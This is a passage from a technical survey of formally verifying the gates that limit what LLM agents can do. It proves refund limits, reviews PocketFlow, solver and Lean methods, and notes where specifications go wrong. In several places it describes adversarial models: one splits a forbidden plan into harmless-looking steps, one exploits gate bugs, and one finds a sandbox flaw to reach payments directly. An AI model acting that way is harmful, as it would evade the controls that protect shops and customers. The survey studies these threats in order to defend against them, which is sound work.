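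Models score lower on harder material. On planning problems with durations and quantities, only 7% to 25% of the two models' descriptions matched the reference, though a description can differ from the reference and still be right. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 1,475 formulas in temporal logic, put them into English and asked models to recover the formulas from the English. Claude Opus 4.7 got 68% to 69% right and GPT-5.5 got 63% to 67%, and accuracy fell as the formulas grew. Software generated these formulas at random, and some are far more complicated than anything a shop would write. The English was also sometimes wrong or unclear, and average scores rose by about ten percentage points after people rewrote 29% of the paraphrases.

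Simple formulas can also go wrong. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that, for one requirement, models often reversed the if-then. For the refund agent, "refund → approved" means that every refund has approval. The reverse, "approved → refund", means that every approved case gets a refund, but allows refunds that nobody approved.

The best published score for specifications of small programs is low, but much of the difficulty lies in the measurement. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether each specification accepted correct outputs and rejected outputs from deliberately broken programs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed on 28% of 164 problems. However, a correct output counted as accepted only if a language model found a formal proof that the specification allowed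 it. When the researchers ran this acceptance test on specifications written by human experts, the best model found all the proofs for only 30% of the problems, so a low score does not show that the specification was bad.

Mondl and colleagues' pipeline turned an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar. Other researchers had already coded 23 of those rules by hand. Even with the handwritten rules in place, the Cedar policies blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs that tried to write to a record. Mondl and colleagues see this as evidence of wider coverage, but they did not measure whether the agent could still do its job. A policy that refused every write would have scored higher.

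### Why cheap proofs make specification the bottleneck

*AuXSpec* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, describes specification as a barrier that matters more as models get better at writing code and proving it correct. This is because proofs are easy to check. A model can try a thousand times to prove that a gate meets its specification, and software will reject every faulty attempt. No such checker exists for the specification itself, and according to *Intent Formalization* (2026), the user is the only authority on whether it is right. It is also easier to prove that a gate meets a weak specification, so rewarding finished proofs also rewards weak specifications.

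Better translation cannot settle what the shop meant. Translation is improving quickly, and if scores on Planetarium rose from 25% to 100% in two years, it might not remain the bottleneck. But a benchmark compares the model's formula with a reference that somebody has already written, and the shop has no reference. Often it has not decided what it wants. A limit of $1,000 "a day" could apply to each calendar day or to any period of 24 hours. On the calendar reading, the agent may pay out $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after.

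The practical answer is to have a person check the formula. Bayat and colleagues convert each formula into English with fixed grammatical rules and ask the user to confirm it before anything runs. Because no model writes the English, there is no risk of a model hiding a mistake in the formula by rewording it. The user still has to notice the mistake, which may be hard if the sentence sounds reasonable.

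A second model, at least a small one, is a poor substitute for the user. Rosa and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether formal descriptions were faithful to the text, then checked 24 of its verdicts by hand. It was right in 13 cases, but it had rejected eight faithful descriptions and accepted three unfaithful ones.

### Checks on the specification itself

Some faults in a specification can be found without knowing what the user wanted. Moon and Varshney built several checks for such faults into a pipeline in which Claude models write the specification, the model of the software and the proof. They applied it to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, and aimed to prove a theorem covering every action that a language model could propose. They call three of the checks "gates", but these examine specifications and are unrelated to the gate inside an agent.

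**Type-checking** comes first. The specification must parse, and every name and value in it must have a consistent type. This catches misspelt field names and comparisons between an amount and a date.

**A vacuity test** checks whether a specification is trivially true. For example, "Every refund above $5,000 has a manager's approval" holds for the refund agent only because the agent can never pay that much. Moon and Varshney reduce the invariant to almost nothing and remove the contents of the proof steps. If the verifier still accepts the result, the specification contained nothing that needed proof.

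**A deliberate error** tests whether the specification rules out incorrect code. In the pipeline, a model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file, and verification has to fail. An engineer can test the refund agent in a similar way by deleting the daily limit from the gate's code. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't include the limit.

The pipeline also uses an **information barrier**. The step that writes the safety property receives a description of the interface and a general template for properties, but not the code. A model that can read the code may write down what the code does as the requirement, and even faulty code would satisfy that specification. Later steps can read the code but cannot weaken the property.

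### An empty condition that passed every test

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two small agents, with and without the barrier. All four runs passed all three gates, and the verifier accepted every final proof.

The first agent read files, and the template had fields for everything it did. The barrier made little difference for this agent. Without the barrier, the specification gained an extra condition and some comments quoting the code, but it did not become a mere description of the code.

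The second agent retrieved documents to answer questions, and the template had no fields for some of what it did. With the barrier, the model had no information about how the code worked, so it used a field from the template to represent the agent's own data, and the safety condition applied to that data. Without the barrier, the model detected the mismatch and left the field blank. The safety condition then applied to every item in a list that was always empty, so it was true whatever the agent did.

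The three gates missed this because they test the main invariant, and the empty condition was one of the consequences that the proof derives from it. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety condition applies to at least one thing in some state the system can reach. For a rule such as G(trigger → F response), the equivalent check is to find a possible run in which the trigger happens.

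This one case in four runs gives the barrier only modest support. The barrier was meant to prevent specifications that merely describe the code, but none appeared even without it. It helped against a different fault, and only because the model lacked the information that would have led it to leave the field blank. The case is much stronger evidence against relying on the three gates alone.

### The refund agent's policy

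Here is a first attempt at the rule for refunds. For an order *o* and an amount *a*, the gate allows `refund(o, a)` if all of these hold:

- the order belongs to the logged-in customer;
- the agent has not escalated the order;
- refunded(*o*) + *a* ≤ the price paid or $100, whichever is lower;
- today + *a* ≤ $1,000.

After allowing a refund, the gate adds *a* to two running totals: refunded(*o*) for the order and today for the whole shop. The safety property is G(today ≤ $1,000), or "today's recorded refunds never exceed $1,000". The proof is easy because the gate checks the new total before every change.

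The shop can still lose any amount of money. In the agent's design, `refund` takes a positive number of cents, but the engineer has declared *a* as an ordinary integer, and integers can be negative. Suppose the payment provider ignores requests for negative amounts:

| Action | Recorded total | Money paid out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten refunds of $100 on ten orders | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| `refund` of −$100 on the tenth order | $900 | $1,000 |
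| `refund` of $100 on the tenth order | $1,000 | $1,100 |

The negative refund lowers both running totals, so the gate accepts another $100 refund on an order that has already been fully refunded. The model can keep repeating the last two steps. The recorded total never exceeds $1,000, and the theorem still holds. If the provider instead treated a negative refund as a charge, the agent would take $100 from a customer's card.

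The checks described above would not catch this. The types are consistent, the property is not vacuous, and the proof would fail without the daily limit. A user who read the property in English would probably approve it. The fault is that the property concerns the gate's own record rather than the shop's money. Someone who wrote the property without seeing the gate's code would not have known about the variable "today" and would have been more likely to write about payments.

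The correction has two parts. The gate gets a fifth condition, *a* > 0, which closes the hole. The property also changes. Let paid be the money that the provider has sent out for refunds accepted today, and paid(*o*) the money it has sent out for order *o*. The specification now requires:

G(paid ≤ today ≤ $1,000)

and, for every order,

G(paid(*o*) ≤ refunded(*o*) ≤ the price paid or $100, whichever is lower).

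The new property would have exposed the original mistake. A negative refund lowers `today` but leaves `paid` unchanged, so `paid` can exceed `today` and the proof fails. The property is `paid ≤ today`, not `paid = today`, because a payment may fail after the gate has recorded it. Proving it also requires assuming that the provider never sends more than the gate approved and never sends the same refund twice.

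The agent cannot refund an escalated order, so a customer who persuaded the model to escalate a stranger's order could stop the stranger from getting a refund from the agent. The gate therefore allows `escalate`, like `lookup` and `refund`, only for the logged-in customer's own orders. It allows `reply` at any time. The shop chooses calendar days for the daily limit and accepts that the agent could pay out $2,000 within a few minutes around midnight.

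## Proving the gate safe for every possible model output

The refund agent's policy now sets five conditions on every refund. The next step is to prove that a gate enforcing them keeps the shop within its limits. The model chooses every action that reaches the gate, so the proof has to assume something about the model. The safest assumption is that the model returns some value of the action type, and nothing more.

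### The arbitrary-output assumption

In verification tools, this assumption is called havoc. In the Dafny program verifier, an engineer assigns an asterisk to a variable instead of a value. The *Statements* chapter of the Dafny reference manual describes the variable's resulting value as "arbitrary but type-correct". Dafny accepts the program only if it can prove the stated properties for every such value.

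For the refund agent, the proof covers a model that requests refunds of one cent or a trillion dollars, on any order, a thousand times in a row. It holds however likely such requests are. Whether the model has misread an email, is controlled by an attacker or is itself malicious, it can send the gate only sequences of the same four actions, and the proof covers every sequence.

The proof also covers a model that behaves well for a month and then starts to misbehave, as Shashank (2026) explains in *FCP*. Whatever happens inside the model, it takes the conversation so far, including customers' messages and tool results, and produces the next proposal. Each run therefore produces one sequence of proposals, even with random sampling, and the proof covers every such sequence.

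The assumption that the model may produce any output also covers a model that never does anything useful, so it can't support a proof that the model will answer a customer. It can support proofs that the agent will never do certain things, and that ordinary code will carry out duties that don't require waiting for the model.

### The induction for the refund agent

A proof by induction shows that an invariant is true at the start and that every possible step keeps it true, so it holds throughout a run of any length.

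The property to prove is G(`paid` ≤ `today` ≤ $1,000), where `today` is the gate's running total and `paid` is the money actually sent. Direct induction on this property fails. When the provider sends $30, `paid` rises by $30, and the proof must show that `paid` still does not exceed `today`. That is true only because the gate added the $30 to `today` earlier, which the property does not record.

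The remedy is to prove something stronger. Let `pending` be the total of today's accepted refunds that the provider has not yet settled. The stronger invariant is:

`paid` + `pending` ≤ `today` ≤ $1,000, and every pending amount is positive.

It implies the original property, because `pending` cannot be negative. It is true at the start, when all three totals are zero. After that, the totals can change only in these ways:

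| Step | `today` | `pending` | `paid` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup`, `reply` or `escalate` | same | same | same |
| The gate refuses `refund(o, a)` | same | same | same |
| The gate accepts `refund(o, a)` | + *a* | + *a* | same |
| The provider sends *x* for a refund of *a* | same | − *a* | + *x* |
| A payment of *a* fails for good | same | − *a* | same |
| Midnight | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows change nothing, so the invariant still holds. When the gate accepts a refund, both sides of `paid` + `pending` ≤ `today` rise by *a*, so the inequality remains true. The new total is at most $1,000 because the gate checked that sum before accepting. The new pending amount is positive because the gate checked that *a* > 0.

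The proof for the provider's step relies on the specification's two assumptions. The first is that the provider never sends more than the gate approved, so *x* ≤ *a*, and `paid` + `pending` cannot grow. The second is that it never sends the same refund twice, because a second payment would raise `paid` after the amount had already left `pending`, and the inequality could fail. A failed payment only lowers the left side of the inequality.

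The totals reset to zero at midnight. If the gate accepts a refund at 11:59 p.m. and the provider pays it three minutes later, the money counts towards the earlier day, whose `pending` total already included it.

The table covers everything the model can do. The amount alone has infinitely many possible values, but the proof needs only a few cases because it treats *a* as a variable. Without the condition *a* > 0, a refund of −$100 would break the invariant in the third row by creating a negative pending amount.

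The same argument proves the limit on each order, with `refunded(o)` in place of `today` and the lower of $100 and the price paid in place of $1,000. An order's totals do not reset at midnight. If staff also pay refunds by hand, the proof for each order needs another row, because those payments do not go through the gate's check.

Induction also deals with an attack that Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, call temporal splitting, in which a model breaks a forbidden plan into small steps that look harmless. They treat the model as an adversary that knows all the rules. In the refund agent, such a model could request a hundred refunds of $11 instead of one of $1,100. The gate would approve ninety of them, totaling $990, and refuse the next because it would bring the running total to $1,001.

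### From an abstract gate to working code

The table describes an abstract gate with three running totals. A working gate also has a database, error handling and several ways to stop early. A proof about the table would remain valid even if the code behaved differently.

Suppose the code keeps a log of the refunds it has accepted today and adds them up whenever it needs the total. It sends each payment request and writes the log entry only after the provider replies. If the connection times out, the code skips the log entry, although the provider may have paid. With $970 in the log, the code could send a $30 refund, lose the connection and still have $970 in the log. It would then accept another $30 refund. This cannot happen in the abstract gate, because accepting a refund always raises `today`.

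Refinement is the standard way to rule out such mismatches. The engineer proves that everything the detailed version can do corresponds to something the abstract version can do. Moon and Varshney use refinement to show that a guarantee about every possible model output holds for the detailed version as well as the abstract one.

Both versions are described as transition systems, each with a starting state and a set of possible steps. In each step, the model returns an action *a* while the system is in state *s*, and the system produces an event *e* and moves to a new state *s*′. A boundary event is an effect that could be observed from outside the system, such as a request for payment. A refusal also counts as a step, with an event recording that nothing happened. Both systems must have a step for every action in every state, so the gate always responds to an action of the right type.

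A boundary policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) is true of the steps it permits. It covers the event *e* as well as the action *a* because a request for $5,000 does no harm if the gate refuses it.

Now let *s*, *e* and Π belong to the abstract system, and let *t*, *f* and Π* be the state, event and policy of the concrete one. The engineer chooses a relation *R* between their states and a relation *Q* between their events. In the example with the log, *R* could hold when the logged refunds add up to `today`. The concrete system refines the abstract one if three conditions hold:

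1. **Matching start.** *R* relates the two starting states.
2. **Step simulation.** Suppose *R* relates *s* and *t*, and the concrete system can respond to action *a* with event *f* and move to *t*′. Then the abstract system can respond to the same *a* with some event *e* and move to some *s*′, where *Q* relates *e* to *f* and *R* relates *s*′ to *t*′.
3. **Preservation of safety.** For every such pair of steps, if Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) is true, then Π*(*t*, *a*, *f*, *t*′) is true.

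The faulty code fails step simulation. After the timeout, it has sent a payment request for $30, but its log still totals $970. The only abstract step that requests $30 leaves `today` at $1,000, so *R* does not relate the new states.

The second condition requires each concrete step to have an abstract match, but the code need not be able to do everything the abstract system can. If the abstract gate may refuse any request, then code that refuses every request also refines it. Refinement therefore preserves safety but doesn't guarantee that the agent will be useful to the shop.

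### The soundness theorem

The theorem applies when every step of the abstract system satisfies Π for every possible sequence of actions and the concrete system refines the abstract one. Every step of the concrete system then satisfies Π*, whichever model supplies the actions.

The proof follows a single run:

1. Take any model and any run of the concrete system with that model. The run contains a sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on.
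2. By the first condition, *R* relates the two starting states.
3. By the second condition, the abstract system has a matching step for *a*₀, which ends in a related state. From there it has a matching step for *a*₁, and so on. This builds an abstract run with exactly the same actions.
4. Every action in that run has the right type. The abstract proof covers all sequences of such actions, so every step of the abstract run satisfies Π.
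5. By the third condition, every step of the concrete run satisfies Π*.

The assumption that the model can output anything matters in the fourth step. If the abstract proof covered only sensible actions, someone would have to prove that the LLM's actions were sensible, and nobody knows how to do that.

The theorem is short because the hard part is satisfying its conditions. The engineer has to find a suitable *R* and usually a stronger invariant, just as the refund proof needed `pending`. Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, which checked it.

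A corollary covers the agent's effects on the outside world. If every visible effect of the running agent corresponds to an event in the concrete system, then every visible effect obeys the policy. The corollary assumes this correspondence, called effect exclusivity, which the theorem cannot prove.

### The PocketFlow verification

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, which Huang released in 2024 as a "100-line" framework. PocketFlow represents an agent as a graph. Each node does a piece of work and returns an action, and a loop uses that action to choose the next node. Larger frameworks such as LangChain have a similar loop, but PocketFlow's is small enough to inspect in full.

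The action type had four variants, and the proof established three properties for every sequence of actions:

- the agent reads only files whose paths begin with the name of its workspace folder;
- it calls only tools on an approved list;
- it takes no more than a set number of steps.

These properties were too weak for the induction on their own, so the proof's invariant also linked the length of the agent's history to its step count and required a halted agent to have reached its limit. Like `pending` in the refund proof, these extra clauses are needed only for the induction.

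Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs in all four runs on the two workflows, including the run that left a safety condition empty. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the graph. Each run used 1.6 million to 3.4 million tokens.

Dafny then translated the verified loop into Python, where a small adapter replaces the asterisk and fetches real actions from a model. When the researchers fed this version both permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events. The translation was tested but not proved correct, so the Dafny compiler remains in the trusted base. The guarantee applies to the translated loop and does not automatically extend to the original PocketFlow code.

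The trusted base also includes the adapter and the parser, which turns the model's text into a typed action. The theorem applies only to typed actions, so "every possible model output" means every possible typed action. If the model writes "refund 40" and the parser reads 400, the refund gate remains safe because it can still check that amount. But Python does not enforce Dafny's types, so if the parser passes on the string "40" instead of the number 40, the theorem does not cover what happens next.

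The proved property about files can hold even when the agent reads outside its workspace, unless other code resolves the path before the check. A path such as `/workspace/../secrets` begins with `/workspace`, but the two dots lead back out of the folder. A link inside the workspace can also point to a file somewhere else. The system in *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) avoids this problem by resolving each path when the program runs, following any links, and rejecting a result outside the permitted folder.

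The formal description of PocketFlow also leaves out concurrency, where several things happen at once. Suppose two copies of the refund agent's gate run at the same time when today's refunds total $950. Each reads the total, finds room for a $50 refund and accepts one, so the shop pays out $1,050. The induction depends on the gate checking and updating the total in a single step. The code must ensure this, for example by locking the total while one copy uses it.

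PocketFlow was a deliberately small test case. Moon and Varshney leave larger frameworks, including LangChain, to future work, and say the real engineering test will be an interface with dozens of kinds of action. The proof needs a case for each kind, so the work will grow with the number of kinds, but four runs on such a small framework give little idea of how fast.

### A returns agent checked as a circuit

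In November 2026, Shashank applied the arbitrary-output assumption to a different kind of system, a single agent that handles returns for an online store. The agent has seven tools, eleven rules and a button that lets the customer ask for a human. Its gate is 91 lines of Python. Software translates the gate into a description of a digital circuit, in which each turn of the conversation is one clock cycle and the model's proposal is an input that can take any value. Programs made for checking hardware can then decide whether a rule always holds.

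Each rule falls into one of three classes. A rule is **enforced** by the gate if it holds for every proposal, **delegated** if it holds only while the model's own proposals follow it, and **broken** if it can fail even when those proposals follow it.

The gate enforced eight of the nine rules that the tools could check. It failed to enforce the ninth because the instructions contradict themselves. A customer who presses the button in the first turn must get a human at once, but the agent must also ask whether there is anything else before it ends the conversation. A plain agent loop without the gate enforced none of them. The solver's first attack on that loop was a $406 refund in the first turn.

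Shashank then made eight faulty copies of the gate, each with one line changed. In six of them, the change turned an enforced rule into a delegated one. For example, one copy no longer checked that the customer had confirmed a refund for the order in question. That mistake has no visible effect while the model asks about the right order, but an attacker who controls the model can exploit it.

Ordinary testing can easily miss such bugs. Three Claude models played the assistant in six scenarios each, and the gate never had to block a proposal in the 18 runs. A gate missing one of its blocking checks would have behaved the same way in those runs. Assuming that the model could output anything is useful even to someone who trusts the model, because it exposes faults in the gate that a well-behaved model would not trigger.

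The gate did change the outcome when a customer failed the identity check twice. All three models explained the failure, but none proposed the required handover to a human, so the gate made the handover itself. A proof that allows for any model output can still cover a duty to act, because ordinary code carries out the duty when the model does not.

The study covers only one agent. Shashank did not prove that the translation into a circuit was correct, though the circuit and the Python code agreed on 6,000 random turns. The result also depends on how people read the rules. Two models' formalisations differed from the reference reading on whether the agent had only to block refunds over $150 or also to hand the case to a human. Under the models' reading, this rule was delegated.

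### Whether the guarantee survives better models

Moon and Varshney describe their guarantee as "invariant to model capability over the modeled typed action boundary". A seminar notice for their work extends the claim to superintelligent and adversarial systems.

This is correct as a claim about the theorem. The proof has no premise about the model's intelligence, training or aims, so none of them can make it false. The shop can therefore replace its model and keep the same proof, but it would have to repeat any test of how often the model makes mistakes.

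The claim is less informative about how safe the agent is, partly because the theorem covers only boundary properties. The refund agent can send a customer any text through `reply`, so a more persuasive model could do more harm, such as talking customers into revealing their card details, without exceeding the refund limit. As models improve, the theorem stays true but may cover a smaller share of the harm they could do.

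Effect exclusivity is also harder to maintain against a capable model. Suppose the gate runs on a computer with a flaw that would let the model reach the payment provider directly. A strong model might find the flaw in minutes, even if a weak one never would. Moon and Varshney reply that such gaps lie in ordinary software, which engineers can inspect and repair, and that this work does not grow with the model's ability. The model's ability does not affect whether a gap exists, but a more capable model is more likely to exploit one, and a gap does damage only when exploited. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reports that many of its most surprising security failures have occurred at access boundaries, which it enforces with tools such as sandboxes.

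### An action that can do anything

The guarantee also depends on what the actions can do. If an engineer adds a fifth action to the refund agent, `run(command)`, which runs any command on the shop's server, the induction table needs a new row. Nobody can fill in that row, because the command might list some files or send $5,000 through the payment provider. `paid` could have any value afterwards, so the invariant is no longer guaranteed.

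The engineer could make the proof succeed by assuming that `run` never changes `paid`, but the theorem might then hold only for the formal description and not for the server. The engineer could instead weaken the property to "the agent takes only the five listed actions", which is easy to prove but no longer limits what the agent can do. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a general-purpose action like `run` removes the guarantee.

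No algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it will ever do something forbidden, so a gate that inspects commands before running them can't always tell whether they are safe. A list of banned words would miss some forbidden commands, because the same command can be written in many ways. The gate could accept only a small set of commands that it can fully analyze, but then `run` would no longer be a general-purpose action.

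Zhou and colleagues let a model write programs while still proving limits on what those programs can do. The model writes in Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows what kinds of effect it can have. The type `Int`, for instance, describes a program that computes a whole number and does nothing else. If a user tells a calculator agent to delete the server's files before working out a factorial, the model might write a program that tries to do so. The type checker rejects the program before it runs, because an `Int` program cannot delete files.

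More useful agents need some effects. One example is an agent that compiles a bibliography and may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer defines a type for programs that can search DBLP, fetch an entry and add a fetched entry to the file. Fetched entries have their own protected type, and only the DBLP function can create values of that type, so the model cannot pass off an invented entry as genuine. The model can still write ordinary code to sort the papers or find the earliest one. It can also call another model, whose programs must satisfy the same or stricter restrictions.

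Like the gate's guarantee, this one holds for any program the model writes and depends on a trusted base that includes the type checker and the developer's library. It covers only where the entries come from, so the agent could still add a genuine entry for the wrong paper.

The refund agent could use the same idea. Instead of `run(command)`, the model would get a small language that allowed any calculation but whose only effects were `lookup`, `refund`, `reply` and `escalate`, each of which would still go through the gate. A program could work out the refund for a parcel of twelve damaged items and then request it. The induction table would need no new row, because it already covers every effect a program could have.

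## Choosing a proof method and estimating its cost

The induction for the refund agent fits in a table of six rows, but it worked only after someone thought to add `pending` to the invariant. Verifiers such as Dafny check each step automatically, but people or language models usually have to supply the invariant. Engineers can avoid some of this work with methods that settle a narrower question or assume more about the model.

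### Asking a solver what a policy change allows

If a shop changes its refund rules every month, somebody has to notice when a change allows more than the shop intended. Users of OpenShell, which NVIDIA describes as an open-source runtime for AI agents, have the same problem. OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which a written policy limits access to files, passwords and networks. A long-running agent may need new permissions as it works. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, argues that reviewing permissions fails at the scale on which agents operate, and proposes checking changes with Z3, the solver that the travel planner used. Amazon Web Services had already proved properties of its cloud permissions in a similar way.

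The basic check is containment, which establishes whether a new policy permits anything that the old one forbade. The solver searches for a request *x* that satisfies

new(*x*) ∧ ¬old(*x*)

If the tool finds a request that the new policy allows and the old one denies, the engineer has a concrete example of what the change would let through. If it proves that no such request exists, the new policy is no looser than the old one.

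Suppose a colleague at the shop rewrites the limit on each order. Let *p* be the price paid, *r* the refunds so far and *a* the new refund, all in dollars:

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is positive | *a* > 0 | *a* > 0 |
| Refunds stay within the price | *r* + *a* ≤ *p* | *r* + *a* ≤ *p* |
| The $100 limit | *r* + *a* ≤ 100 | *a* ≤ 100 |

The change is easy to miss, and both versions could pass for "at most $100". The solver needs numbers that meet all three new conditions and break at least one old one. The first two conditions are the same in both versions, so the third old condition has to fail:

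*a* > 0 ∧ *r* + *a* ≤ *p* ∧ *a* ≤ 100 ∧ *r* + *a* > 100

One solution is *p* = 250, *r* = 100 and *a* = 50. A customer who has already received $100 back for a broken $250 lamp would now get another $50, and could keep asking until the shop had refunded the full price. If the colleague had instead lowered the limit to *r* + *a* ≤ 80, a solution would need *r* + *a* to be at most 80 and also more than 100. The solver would report that no solution exists, which proves that the change is safe in this respect.

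This check needs no invariant, and it can catch changes that the main proof would miss. If the colleague deletes the condition that the order must belong to the logged-in customer, the induction over the totals still succeeds, because that condition doesn't affect the totals. But the containment check fails and returns a counterexample in which a customer gets a refund on another customer's order.

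Whether the solver always reaches an answer depends on the language of the rules. An algorithm can settle every rule that only adds and compares whole numbers. No algorithm can do so for all formulas that multiply unknown whole numbers together, so a solver may return "unknown" for a rule that multiplies a variable percentage by a variable price. Designers of policy languages can leave out features that can keep a solver from reaching an answer. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives decidable comparison of policies as one reason for OpenShell's move to Cedar, the Amazon language that Mondl and colleagues used. Cedar comes with a formally verified engine that developers can build into their own applications (Branscombe, 2026, *Cedar*). Common Expression Language (*CEL*) is a similar choice. Its expressions can read only the data that the surrounding application provides,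 and Z3 can prove that two of them give the same result on all inputs.

A containment check compares the new policy only with the old one, so it cannot show that the old policy was right. The first version of the refund rules accepted negative amounts, and any later version with the same fault would have passed the comparison. The solver also takes *r*, the amount refunded so far, as given and does not check that the gate updates it. The faulty gate that left payments out of *r* after a timeout would therefore pass every comparison of its rules. The solver may also return a case that cannot occur, such as an order with a negative *r*, unless the engineer adds *r* ≥ 0 to the formula.

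Solver checks can't replace an induction like the one for the daily limit until OpenShell's policies cover sequences of requests. Raman lists temporal policies as a planned feature. The project is also new. CNCF (2026), a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, accepted it at its entry level in November 2026.

### Model checking plans and workflows

A model checker examines sequences of steps, so it can find faults that a comparison of policies cannot. A common version, bounded model checking, turns every run of *k* steps into one formula for a solver:

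Init(*s*₀) ∧ Trans(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ ¬Prop(*s*₀, …, *s*ₖ)

Init describes the starting state, Trans the possible steps and Prop the required property. Any solution is a run of *k* steps that breaks the property.

Suppose the two copies of the refund gate run at the same time when the day's total is $950. Each copy reads the total in one step and, if there is room, pays a $50 refund in a later step. With *k* = 3, the formula has no solution and the check finds no fault, because two reads and two payments take four steps. With *k* = 4, the solver finds the fault: both copies read $950, then both pay, and the total reaches $1,050. A bounded check proves the property only up to its bound, unless the engineer also shows that no violation requires a longer run.

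The number of states is the other limit. Refunds on one order can take 10,001 values from $0 to $100 in whole cents, so ten orders have about 10⁴⁰ combinations. Some tools can handle large sets of states without listing them, but engineers usually shrink the description first, for instance to two orders and refunds of $50. They then have to argue that any fault in the full version also appears in the small one. The induction in the previous section doesn't need this argument, because it treats the amount and the order as variables.

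Somebody also has to write the description of the system. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, gave this job to a language model. The task came from PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems in ordinary language, and consisted of deciding whether a given plan was valid. The model translated each plan into a Kripke structure, which consists of a set of states, the possible starting states, the allowed moves between states and a label on each state listing the facts that hold there. The translation had four parts:

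1. Each fact about the world became a variable with the value true or false.
2. The opening description of the problem fixed the starting values.
3. Each action became a change to the variables, with a condition that had to hold beforehand.
4. A counter called "stage" kept the actions in the order of the plan.

The goal became the formula F(goal), which means that the goal eventually holds. The model checker NuSMV then determined whether the plan satisfied the formula. For comparison, the researchers asked the same language models to judge the plans directly.

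| Method | Plans with a verdict | Accuracy on those plans |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o with the model checker | 65.4% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o alone | 100% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 with the model checker | 93.1% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 alone | 100% | 99.6% |

Most of the plans without a verdict had translations that NuSMV could not read. If those plans count as failures, GPT-5 with the model checker was right on about 89% of all plans, which is worse than GPT-5 alone, and it took three times as long. NuSMV presumably checked correctly, but it checked GPT-5's translation of each plan, and Ramani and colleagues found several translations that passed without fully capturing the plan's intent. The study ran GPT-5 with its reasoning effort set to "low". Newer models would probably translate plans better, but they would probably also judge them better without the model checker.

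This task also did little to show the value of model checking, because a fixed list of actions from a known starting state has only one possible run, which a short program could simulate to check the result. Model checking is more useful when a workflow branches, repeats steps or runs several processes at once, since people are bad at imagining all the orders in which things can happen. If the workflow already exists as code or as a graph, ordinary software can convert it into states, so the argument no longer depends on the language model translating it correctly.

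Some tools for agents instead check the log of a finished run against temporal rules. This check is quick and can identify the step that broke a rule. It proves nothing about future runs, so it belongs with testing and auditing, even though the rules look the same as those used in a proof.

### Policy code that a model writes and a verifier checks

Engineers can also have a language model write the gate. The user first clarifies any requirements the model flags as ambiguous, and the model turns the requirements into a specification. It then writes the gate as a policy function, which takes a proposed action and returns "allow" or "refuse". Tests and a program verifier check the function against the specification, and the model repairs it until it passes. The agent's program calls the finished function before every action.

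All the slow work happens before deployment, so the check at run time takes no longer than any other short piece of code. The guarantee is the same as for a hand-written gate, provided the specification is right and the program supplies true facts.

The weak point is that one model may write both the code and the specification. Suppose it misreads the shop's limit and writes a function that allows any refund with *a* ≤ 100. If the specification correctly requires *r* + *a* ≤ 100, the verifier rejects the function, and the customer with the $250 lamp is a counterexample. If the specification contains the same mistake, the proof succeeds even though the function is wrong.

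A faulty statement can also be harder to spot than a wrong limit. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a tool that translates mathematics into Lean. Researchers gave the tool a false step, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The tool declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. The paper also cites a study in which specifications written by language models left out assumptions about inputs, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures.

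A person therefore still has to read the specification, which is much less work than reading the code and the proof. This might take an afternoon for a shop with five conditions on a refund. It could take weeks for a hospital's rules on patient records, and the time saved by not reading the code would then hardly matter.

### Proofs about workflows in Lean

Lean is far more expressive than Cedar or temporal logic. It can state nearly any property a mathematician could write down, including properties of the data passed between steps, but no general procedure finds the proofs. Sankar and colleagues used Lean for the rules of a gate, and *Tether* (2026) includes a computer-checked verification of a policy engine that keeps state.

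*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies Lean to the workflow around the model. A workflow is a graph whose nodes are steps. Each step has an instruction in ordinary language and lists of the variables it reads and writes. The paper's library checks three things.

**Structure.** Lean checks that every step is reachable and that earlier steps produce the variables that later ones read. The result does not depend on the language model. In a refund workflow, this check would catch a step that calculates the refund from `price` when no earlier step has looked up the order.

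Each step has a precondition, which must hold before it, and a postcondition, which should hold after it. For example, the look-up step's postcondition might be that the record has a price field, and the next step's precondition might be that this field exists. Lean proves that the postconditions of earlier steps imply the preconditions of later ones. A language model writes these conditions from the instructions.

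The library then examines each recorded run of the agent and finds the step whose postcondition failed. Lean evaluates the precise conditions, Python programs check some others, and another language model judges those stated only in ordinary language.

The proofs about meaning rest on an assumption called *LLMExec*. For every step *i* and every state Π in which the precondition holds, it requires that the model can reach a state Π′ in which the postcondition holds:

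Π ⊨ preᵢ ⇒ ∃Π′ such that Π′ = LLM(*v*ᵢ, Π) and Π′ ⊨ postᵢ

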